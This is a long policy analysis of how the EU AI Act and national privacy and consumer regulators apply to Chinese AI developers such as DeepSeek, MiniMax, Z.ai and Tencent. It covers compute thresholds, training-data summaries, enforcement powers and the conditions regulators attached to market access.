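Under the Act, a model's parameter count is only one of the factors the Commission can consider when it decides individually whether to place a model in the systemic-risk class. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, wrongly says that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters owe the full systemic-risk duties, open source or not. A dense model with 70 billion parameters passes the Act's training-compute threshold only after about 24 trillion training tokens, and Kimi K2 is well below the threshold despite having a trillion parameters in total.

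This power to designate models individually matters for efficient developers. The Commission can designate a model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, based on factors such as its number of users. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation even if its models were below the threshold.

### The review of the threshold

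DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the threshold look less reliable. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that many models were probably above it, but that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computing power. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add measures of what models can do.

If the Commission raises the threshold, fewer Chinese models will have systemic-risk duties. But if it adds capability tests, those duties could also apply to a powerful model trained with little compute. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

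The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April the threshold was unchanged and the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). This uncertainty gives a developer near the threshold a reason to put off expensive compliance work that a higher threshold might make unnecessary.

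### Licences that exclude Europe

A developer may try to avoid the duties by forbidding European use in its licence, as Tencent has done for several of its Hunyuan models. The European Commission accepts this in one situation, where the developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU and that company builds it into a product that it sells in Europe. The developer normally remains the model's provider, but if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

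That company must then provide a training summary for a model it did not train, and possibly a systemic-risk evaluation. It may persuade the developer to help, or it may choose another model. Either way, the developer has no duty under EU law to make the model safer.

The guidelines are less clear about a developer that excludes Europe in its licence but leaves the weights online for Europeans to download. They count an upload for direct download in the EU as placing the model on the market, but do not explain how a licence that forbids European use affects this. Excluding Europe also disqualifies the developer from the open-source exemption, because the licence no longer allows everyone to use the model.

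Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company never releases. The guidelines give the example of a model that a company uses only internally, but for work essential to a service it offers others in the EU.

### European companies that build on a Chinese model

When a European company builds an unmodified Chinese model into its product, the Chinese developer remains the model's provider and keeps the duties for the model. The European company has whatever duties the Act places on the finished product.

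Under the guidelines, modifying the model changes this only if the new training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A third is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3 and about 2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, both far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

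Even when a company's modification exceeds that level, its ordinary duties cover only the modification. A company that heavily modifies a systemic-risk model, however, takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version. The Commission expects few companies to reach this level at present. Legal responsibility for a Chinese model therefore usually stays with its developer, even when a European company has changed the model's behaviour with training below that level.

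### The timetable

Three dates matter for model developers:

- On 2 August 2025, the duties began for newly released models.
- On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- On 2 August 2027, models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must also comply.

The August 2027 deadline may give Chinese developers more time than it first appears. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same large initial training run as one model. DeepSeek built R1 and several later updates from DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, so it could argue that the deadline applies to all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from a new training run, so it does not qualify for the delay. The guidelines also do not require developers to retrain older models where past steps can't be redone, but developers must disclose and justify this.

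In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in medical devices. It left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market, and propose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes these powers to Chinese business readers, along with new complaint channels, including ones for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model.

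The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and under *Article 92* the request must state the possible fine for refusing. A further regulation on how the Commission does this took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers technical access, independent experts and a provider's right to respond, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation's draft allowed the Commission to demand access to source code, weights and hosting systems, according to the law firm CMS. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft also provided for urgent orders to keep a model off the market before the Commission had finished its case.

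The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's 7% maximum applies to banned uses of AI. For a small developer, the €15 million figure is the higher one. MiniMax's 2025 revenue was $79 million, so 3% would be about $2.4 million, but €15 million would be roughly a fifth of its revenue. For Alibaba, 3% would be billions of dollars.

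### Reach over a company with no EU office

Under the Act, the Commission can act against a company that has no EU office. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission's powers apply wherever a provider is headquartered, and that the Commission can fine a provider merely for refusing a request for information.

The fine may be hard to collect, as under the GDPR, because the Commission cannot count on a Chinese court to enforce it against a developer with no assets in Europe. Article 54 requires a representative whom the Commission can contact, but it exempts open models below the systemic-risk threshold. A difference of a few trillion training tokens may therefore determine whether DeepSeek has to appoint a representative for V4-Pro.

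Restricting market access is probably the stronger threat. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could lose its European subscribers and API customers, but it may refuse to obey. The Commission would then need help from app stores, cloud companies or websites that host the model's weights. Apple and Google declined a request from Berlin's state privacy regulator to remove the DeepSeek app, though that regulator's powers differ from the Commission's.

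The Commission also has few people for this work. Its unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September, the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit (cited in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

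With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies report. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own statements about computing and test results, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those statements (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer just above the computing threshold could report a figure just below it, and the AI Office would struggle to disprove this without records of the training.

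The AI Office has nevertheless begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Answering a request takes a developer less work than a full risk evaluation, but it creates a record that the AI Office can compare with later tests.

### Similar laws elsewhere

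South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has the closest comparable duties in Asia. It requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to set up a system for handling safety incidents. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is estimated at roughly a tenth of the Korean threshold, and every other model in the table at less than a tenth. Foreign companies with enough revenue or users in Korea have to appoint a local representative. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the fines are small.

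California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires covered developers to publish information about a new model's risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million. By the table's estimates, none of these Chinese models reaches the threshold, so a developer could sell them in California and South Korea without meeting either law's requirements for the largest models.

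## Public records: which Chinese developers have signed, published or stayed out

None of the seven main Chinese developers has signed the General-purpose AI Code of Practice or the separate transparency code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's published lists. But by early December 2026, five of the seven had published the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. The public record shows some compliance, mostly with the least demanding duty, but almost nothing about how the companies test their models for danger.

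### The two codes

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese company was on the list, and neither was Meta.

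The transparency code has far more signatories. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. The code has one section for companies that provide generative AI systems and another for organisations that use them. Model developers can sign the first section even if they don't have a chatbot. The computer maker Lenovo signed both sections, and a legal commentary on Huxiu noted in August that it was the only Chinese company the Commission had singled out. Lenovo is not one of the main model developers, so we can learn little from its signature about how Chinese companies train or test their models.

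Signing the EU's general-purpose AI code is weak evidence of safety, because a company can sign before it has changed anything. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere".

A missing signature is also weak evidence of non-compliance. Meta has not signed the general-purpose code but has signed the transparency code and published training-data summaries for several models. Z.ai says that it has not signed the general-purpose code but that its web crawler follows websites' instructions, one of the measures in the code's copyright chapter.

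Some Chinese developers would gain little by signing the general-purpose code. For a developer of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold, only the copyright chapter covers a duty it has.

### Training-data summaries since August

The training-data summary is the easiest of the Act's requirements for outsiders to check because the provider has to publish it. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and note that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their copyright and data protection rights. Even a complete summary is therefore not a safety report.

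Chinese developers had published very little when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reported only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models. It thought the gap should particularly interest the AI Office because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was reportedly comparable to larger American models.

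Four months later, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries, eight of them from Chinese developers. ByteDance had four, MiniMax had two, and DeepSeek and Tencent had one each. The tracker omits Z.ai, which links to four more summaries on its *Transparency* page.

Some of this growth may come from better searching. The researchers complained in August that summaries were very hard to find, and the tracker does not give publication dates, so DeepSeek, Tencent or ByteDance could have published before August without them noticing. Z.ai, however, dated version 1.0 of its GLM-5 summary 21 August 2026, six months after it released the model and 19 days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

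MiniMax's *Transparency* page cites Article 53 of the AI Act and says the company publishes the summary to support customers who want to deploy its model in the EU. This is unusually direct evidence that foreign rules and customers changed what a Chinese developer does, because the document matches the foreign demand the company cites, and Chinese law would give it no reason to fill in an EU template.

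### The record by developer

The table covers the seven main developers. "Not found" means we found no public document, though the company may still have one. The grades are from the AI Accountability Lab; the first is for transparency and the second is for usefulness.

| Developer | EU training-data summary | Grades | EU representative | Published safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M3, by 7 August 2026; H3, by early December 2026 | M3: C+ and C; H3: not yet graded | Customer of a representative firm, service not stated | Not found |
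| Z.ai | GLM-5 family, 21 August 2026; three others, undated | Not graded | "N/A" in the GLM-5 summary | Not found |
| Tencent | Hy3, by early December 2026 | C+ and C | Not found | Not found |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro and three image or video models, by early December 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro: C and D+ | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | V4, by early December 2026 | D+ and D+ | For privacy law, since May 2025; for the AI Act, not found | 12-page report on R1, 2025 |
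| Alibaba | Not found; general statement, 4 January 2026 | None | Not found | Not found |
| Moonshot AI | Not found | None | Not found | Section in the Kimi K2 report, July 2025 |

We found no separate copyright policy for any of the seven. The Act requires a provider to have such a policy but not to publish it, so not finding one is only weak evidence that a provider lacks one. Z.ai describes some of its copyright measures in its GLM-5 summary.

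The search also found no published safety framework of the kind described in the code's safety chapter. The EU requires this kind of work only from developers of systemic-risk models, and they can send it to the AI Office without publishing it. If DeepSeek had assessed the risks of V4-Pro for the AI Office, for example, the public might not know.

The two safety evaluations in the table predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, and both cover models released before the EU obligations took effect. They appeared in research papers, so scientific reputation explains them at least as well as EU law does.

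Alibaba comes closest to publishing a training-data summary without using the EU's template. In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan* (2026), a statement on training data for its language and video models, the company says it used public internet content, private data from partners, paid labelling and synthetic data. It also describes removing harmful content before training and building datasets to teach the model safe behaviour. But the statement does not name a crawler or any particular dataset, so a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of the next Qwen model cannot tell from it which crawler to block. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* found the same gap in Alibaba's earlier technical report on Qwen3. Stanford gave Alibaba points for disclosing the size of its training data and its use of synthetic data, but none for disclosing its public datasets, crawling or licensed data.

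Moonshot has published details of its Chinese model and algorithm filings, but these address a different legal requirement from the EU summary. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and will find it hard to argue that the model's EU summary is not yet due. The August 2027 deadline for older models could apply only if K3 came from the same initial training run as one of them.

### How much a summary reveals

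*The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (2026) shows how a company can complete the template without disclosing much. In it, Z.ai ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Z.ai had already published a more exact figure, 28.5 trillion, when it released GLM-5. The template requires only a range, so the AI Office could not use this answer to estimate whether the model had passed the systemic-risk threshold.

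Companies filling in the template are also asked to list the most relevant domain names they crawled. Z.ai lists ".com, .org, .net" and regional endings, plus broad categories such as code-hosting and reference sites, a description that fits almost any website. Z.ai does name its crawler, GLMBot, so website owners can block it.

Another answer on the form is unclear. Z.ai ticks "No" when asked whether it trained the model on users' conversations, but comments that it uses such data where users have opted in. Z.ai may mean that it did not use such data for these models but reserves the right to do so in future.

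Z.ai's summary for GLM-5 names a Singapore company as the provider and gives "N/A" for its EU representative. This may be lawful if GLM-5 qualifies for the open-source exemption, since its main training run used an estimated two-thirds of the computing set as the systemic-risk threshold. But the summary also covers GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, so whether "N/A" is lawful depends partly on how much computing went into those updates.

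Developers also have a financial reason to be vague about their training data. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in the United States in September 2025, alleging that its video generator Hailuo AI copied their characters. Before its Hong Kong listing, MiniMax told prospective investors that in the worst case the studios could win up to $75 million on their claims, almost as much as its 2025 revenue. It also warned that a court could make it remove data and retrain its models. A detailed list of sources could help copyright owners bring more such claims. The largest fine MiniMax would face under the AI Act is about €15 million, so publishing a thin summary may look less risky than publishing a detailed one.

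### Western developers disclosed little too

Vague training-data summaries are common among the largest Western developers. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in early 2026 that leading commercial developers had offered only broad descriptions, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates. When the AI Accountability Lab reviewed 38 summaries in August, most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose contents change over time, but didn't say which version.

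By December, Chinese developers' grades overlapped with those of American developers. The AI Accountability Lab gave MiniMax's M3 and Tencent's Hy3 the same grades as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and slightly better marks for usefulness than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek ranked below all of these, ahead of only Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4. Smaller European projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus, got the best grades. Commercial secrecy and legal risk therefore seem to explain the quality of a summary better than nationality does.

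Large Western developers also appear to have published no summary for some of their models. The tracker lists 46 models that, on a preliminary assessment, need a summary but do not appear to have one. Google made 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four, and all three companies have signed the general-purpose code. No Chinese model is on this list, but that does not mean Chinese developers comply better, because Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear anywhere in the tracker and neither seems to have published a summary.

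Similar grades for American and Chinese developers' training-data summaries do not imply similar safety work. Most of the leading American developers have publicly committed to the code's safety chapter, but the Chinese developers have made no such commitment to the EU.

### The AI Office's first requests

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, announced the AI Office's 24 August 2026 requests that week in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

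The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they physically protect their data centres. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions concern model-level work, so the answers would reveal much more about safety than a training-data summary does. Some advanced developers did not get the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

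The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies with questions about copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. The Commission did not name the companies, but Virkkunen said they were located across the world.

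No Chinese company has been confirmed as a recipient. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent fit the criteria, since the researchers in Dublin had found no summaries from them just over two weeks earlier. Moonshot also fits. They were probably included, but the Commission may have known of documents the researchers had missed, or may have started with other companies.

Another hint comes from the lawyer Mätzler, who wrote in December about the requests and about seeing the AI Office's earlier, cooperative approach first-hand while representing model providers. He does not name any recipient of the requests. He founded Prighter, which acts as EU representative for foreign companies. Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act* page shows the logos of MiniMax and Kling AI, a Chinese video generator, among its customers. But the firm also sells representation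 under privacy and other laws, and the page does not show which service either company bought.

The AI Office called its letter a "simple request for information", but Mätzler found it less simple. The Office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or found another way to meet its three chapters. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. If a Chinese developer near the threshold received the letter, it would have had to take a position on whether it was above or below it.

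A company can ignore the first letter without an immediate fine. The Commission can then send another request that carries a fine for not replying, as Euractiv explains. The letters were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Their effect on Chinese developers depends on whether the Commission follows up with those that don't reply.

Requests may have prompted some of the summaries that appeared in the tracker between August and December. Requests cannot explain all the Chinese summaries, because MiniMax and Z.ai had published theirs before 24 August. The start of enforcement, informal contact with the Commission or customer requests are more plausible causes for those two.

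### Licences that keep Europe out

Tencent has sometimes avoided the EU. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent was clearly aware of legal risk in these places, but the AI Act cannot be the only reason, because the UK has no equivalent law. Privacy and copyright rules may also have mattered.

Such a licence protects the developer more than it protects Europeans. Someone in Paris can still download weights posted on a public website, and the model is no safer than the one available in Singapore. The exclusion may deter cautious companies, since they would be using the model without permission.

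Tencent did, however, prepare an EU summary for Hy3, its new flagship language model, which suggests that it does not want to avoid Europe entirely. Hy3 was among the most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, so Tencent had more to gain from foreign customers than it did with a free video model. It may now decide model by model whether to exclude Europe or comply with EU rules.

### Why developers stay out

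Cost explains only some of the gaps. Prighter advertises representation under the AI Act for between €420 and €4,752 a year, a trivial expense even for a startup. Z.ai's training-data summary is only a few pages long, so if Alibaba or Moonshot has not published one, the cost of writing it is probably not the reason, although the legal risk of disclosing sources might be. Cost is a better explanation for avoiding the code's safety chapter, which commits signatories to repeated risk evaluations, outside testers and strong security.

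Small European revenue is a more convincing reason, at least for DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, argue that the company reached a huge global audience while "treating Western markets as optional". They cite Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 11% to 18% in parts of Africa. DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1 came out, despite the investigations in Europe. The company did not appoint a representative under EU privacy law until late May 2025, about four months after Italy banned its service.

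In January 2025 DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that EU privacy law did not apply to it, but by December 2026 it had published a summary under the EU's AI law. The summary has the lowest transparency grade of any Chinese summary graded so far, which would be consistent with a company that wants to avoid trouble in Europe but will make little effort to do so.

Across the seven developers, dependence on foreign markets only roughly predicts publication. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad and was the first to publish. ByteDance, which also published, has a large European business in TikTok that a regulator can reach. Moonshot and Alibaba do not fit this pattern. Moonshot's K3 licence is designed to earn money from companies that host the model, and Alibaba has industrial customers in Europe. Huxiu reports that Siemens, for example, is building Qwen into its software for managing product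 design and manufacture. These customers may not have asked for the EU form, or may have accepted private assurances.

Weak enforcement fits the timing better. The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for another year. At the end of that year, the researchers in Dublin could find only one Chinese summary. Within four months of enforcement starting, the researchers or Z.ai had published summaries from four more developers. Western developers also published many of their summaries late, which suggests that both groups were waiting to see whether the rule had consequences.

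The Huxiu commentary offers a different explanation, that Chinese developers fear their own government. Beijing is considering limits on exporting the most advanced models, which it increasingly sees as strategic assets. In the commentary's view, a developer that signed an EU code and promoted its open weights in Europe might hasten those limits, while one that stayed out would face costlier EU scrutiny. Even running a model on European servers for European customers could require a Chinese export licence and a review of data leaving the country.

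Fear that Beijing will punish foreign exposure does not explain much about the transparency code. Promising to label AI-generated images does not send model weights abroad, and Chinese developers kept publishing powerful models for anyone to download during the same months. If they feared punishment, releasing those models would be a greater risk than signing the code. The explanation is more plausible for the general-purpose code's safety chapter, under which a developer shares detailed information about its most capable models with a foreign authority and normally lets independent evaluators test them. No Chinese developer has publicly given this fear as its reason.

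Limits on exporting weights would also change the EU's leverage. If Beijing stopped free downloads but allowed paid access, European customers would have to use a developer's own service or a licensed host. The developer would lose the open-source exemption, have to provide full documentation, and earn European revenue that the AI Office could threaten. If Beijing stopped paid access as well, Chinese developers would have no European market for their most advanced models and no commercial reason to meet European rules.

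## Cases where regulators made access conditional on changes

The best-documented cases all concern DeepSeek. Well before the AI Office could enforce the AI Act, privacy and consumer regulators in South Korea, Italy, Greece and Germany each told the company to make specific changes, and published records show how it responded. DeepSeek rewrote its privacy terms and promised clearer warnings, but it did not meet what was probably the most burdensome demand.

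### South Korea

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The policy left out details that Korean law requires, such as how the company destroys personal data. On 31 January the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator, asked DeepSeek what it did with users' data. The company had no representative in the country, so the PIPC had to email its questions, according to Christakis and Raj.

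The PIPC then recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads while it fixed the problems, and DeepSeek did so on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it. Some Korean ministries also barred the app from their own devices, but the public's access depended on the privacy case.

The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, had received everything users typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the interface, but the PIPC found that neither purpose required the full text.

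DeepSeek had made most of its changes before the findings came out:

- On 17 March, it gave users a way to keep what they typed out of AI training.
- On 28 March, it gave the PIPC a revised privacy policy written for Korea.
- On 10 April, it stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano.
- During the inspection, it added an age check to enforce its own ban on users under 14, and fixed several security weaknesses.
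- It also deleted a clause saying that it collected users' typing patterns, which it told the PIPC it had never done in any country.
- On 28 April, it published the Korean-language policy, which names the four foreign companies and lets users refuse the transfer of their data.

Downloads resumed that day, just over ten weeks after they had stopped.

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* points out that DeepSeek had complied only in part. The PIPC had told it to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano, but officials had not yet seen evidence that it had done so. DeepSeek could keep sending other data to three companies in China, as long as it had a legal basis, told users and let them refuse.

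The PIPC let DeepSeek decide when its app was ready to return, so the app could come back before the regulator had checked everything, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume*. The PIPC's corrective recommendations became legally binding when DeepSeek accepted them. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report its progress, and the PIPC promised at least two follow-up reviews.

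There is little public record of those reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* page, part of a database of technology regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The PIPC issued that finding during a competition for examples of good government work, so it offers little independent confirmation. In December the PIPC announced that organisations had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 corrective measures due in the first half of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) names many of those organisations but not DeepSeek. It is still not publicly known whether Volcano deleted the old prompts.

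The evidence of why DeepSeek cooperated is unusually direct. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, told reporters on 27 March that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important" and had promised to try to comply with the law (Asia Business Daily, 2025). Ko was relaying what the company had said, and a company that wants a regulator's approval would probably say this whether or not it was true. But DeepSeek's actions fit the statement. It appointed a Korean representative soon after the first inquiry, and a Korean privacy annex would serve little purpose if the company did not want Korean users.

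### Italy's data protection authority

DeepSeek treated Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, differently. The Garante sent its questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

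The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), lists several breaches that DeepSeek could have fixed. The company had not answered the main questions about its use of data. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. It stored the data in China without the security safeguards that the GDPR requires, and it had no representative in the EU. The Garante warned that disobeying the order could bring criminal penalties as well as fines.

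DeepSeek kept its app out of the Italian app stores, but its website stayed online. On 30 January, the Garante found that registered users could still log in. On 10 December, more than ten months after the order, officials at Italy's competition authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" into the chatbot and got a friendly reply. AGCM (2025), the authority's decision in a separate case, records the exchange as evidence that DeepSeek is not a search engine. If the officials were in Italy, as seems likely, DeepSeek lost little from the block beyond its place in the app stores, which it had given up before the order.

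The block was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj, and no later decision lifting it is known. The Garante had also blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2023, but restored access within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. The Garante therefore seems to have made DeepSeek's market access conditional on its conduct, with a precedent for regaining it. OpenAI's case continued despite its cooperation, and the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed.

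DeepSeek made some of the changes the Garante wanted. On 14 February 2025, two weeks after the order, it published a privacy policy with a section for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. This section gave the legal bases for the company's uses of data, explained users' rights and stated that DeepSeek stored their data in China.

But when Christakis and Raj reviewed the latest version of DeepSeek's policy in January 2026, it still did not explain how the company collects personal data from the web for training. They also wrote that European users did not have the training opt-out that Koreans had received ten months earlier. They relied mainly on the policy's wording, so the app may have had an opt-out setting that the policy did not describe.

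### Greece and Germany

By mid-February 2025, regulators or consumer groups in twelve other EU countries had opened inquiries, filed complaints or warned the public about DeepSeek. A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the privacy regulator of the country where that office is. DeepSeek had no EU office, so every national regulator could pursue it separately. Few of these actions have led to a published result. Ireland's regulator, for example, asked DeepSeek for information on 29 January and a year later had published nothing further about it.

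Greece's data protection authority got a quick result by making one specific demand. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU. A week later DeepSeek reported that it had appointed the Austrian firm Prighter, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Italy's Garante had identified the same breach four months earlier, but as one item in a long list.

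On 6 May the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for sending data there. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Google and Apple did not have to remove DeepSeek's app. Google said "We don't intend to remove the app", and Apple had not responded by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. DeepSeek had ignored the commissioner, but its app was still in both German stores in January 2026 and it had kept its German users.

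Berlin's third option was much harder to meet than the Greek order. DeepSeek would have had to show that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies, and that users cannot enforce their rights there. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law, but it could perhaps have met part of the objection by storing European data elsewhere, which would have cost much more than hiring a representative. Christakis also disputes the legal basis for Berlin's demand, so DeepSeek may have thought a court would side with it.

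### Italy's competition authority

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. It opened a case on 2 April 2025 over DeepSeek's failure to warn users properly about hallucinations, which are false or invented answers. It tried to send DeepSeek notice of the case that day but got no acknowledgement, so it published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June. Press reports therefore often date the investigation from June.

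DeepSeek's chatbot carried a warning, but it said only that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only", and it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025), by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that users could find a fuller warning only by scrolling to the bottom of the homepage and opening the terms of use, which were also in English. AGCM thought people might wrongly trust the answers on health, money or law. BDK Advokati adds that the AI Act would not have required DeepSeek to warn users about hallucinations, so consumer law covered something the AI Act did not.

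DeepSeek at first argued that its existing notices were enough and that no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations. But by September it had hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing and offered to make changes. AGCM made the company's commitments binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

DeepSeek promised to make several changes, which it set out in an attachment to the decision, AGCM's *PS12942* (2025):

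- A permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users always to check the answers because they may be inaccurate, with a similar notice on the sign-up page.
- An extra notice after answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
- A full Italian translation of the terms of use, linked from the sign-up page and the permanent notice.
- Training in Italian consumer law for the relevant staff.
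- Technical work to reduce hallucinations.

The company had 90 days to make the changes and 120 days to report on them. AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million if it breaks the commitments. Repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days.

DeepSeek's technical commitment is the only one in these cases that directly concerns how the model behaves. DeepSeek said it would filter low-quality material out of its training data, train the model on question-and-answer pairs aimed at reducing hallucinations, and let the model look up current information from reliable sources. AGCM praised this as an attempt to reduce hallucinations at their root.

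However, DeepSeek described much of this as work it had already done. For example, it said it had built question-and-answer pairs and adjusted the system that scores the model's answers during training so that it penalises hallucinations. DeepSeek gave no current error rate, target or test for judging progress, so AGCM would struggle to check this model-level commitment. AGCM also did not need the commitment, because it had decided that the notices and translations were enough to resolve the case. Every developer has commercial reasons to reduce false answers, so a later improvement would be weak evidence that AGCM had caused it.

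### The same demand to Mistral and Nova AI

AGCM opened similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot app Nova AI, and also closed them after the companies made commitments. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, both companies promised warnings in the chat. Mistral also agreed to translate its website and help pages into Italian, and Nova AI agreed to explain that it provides access to other companies' models.

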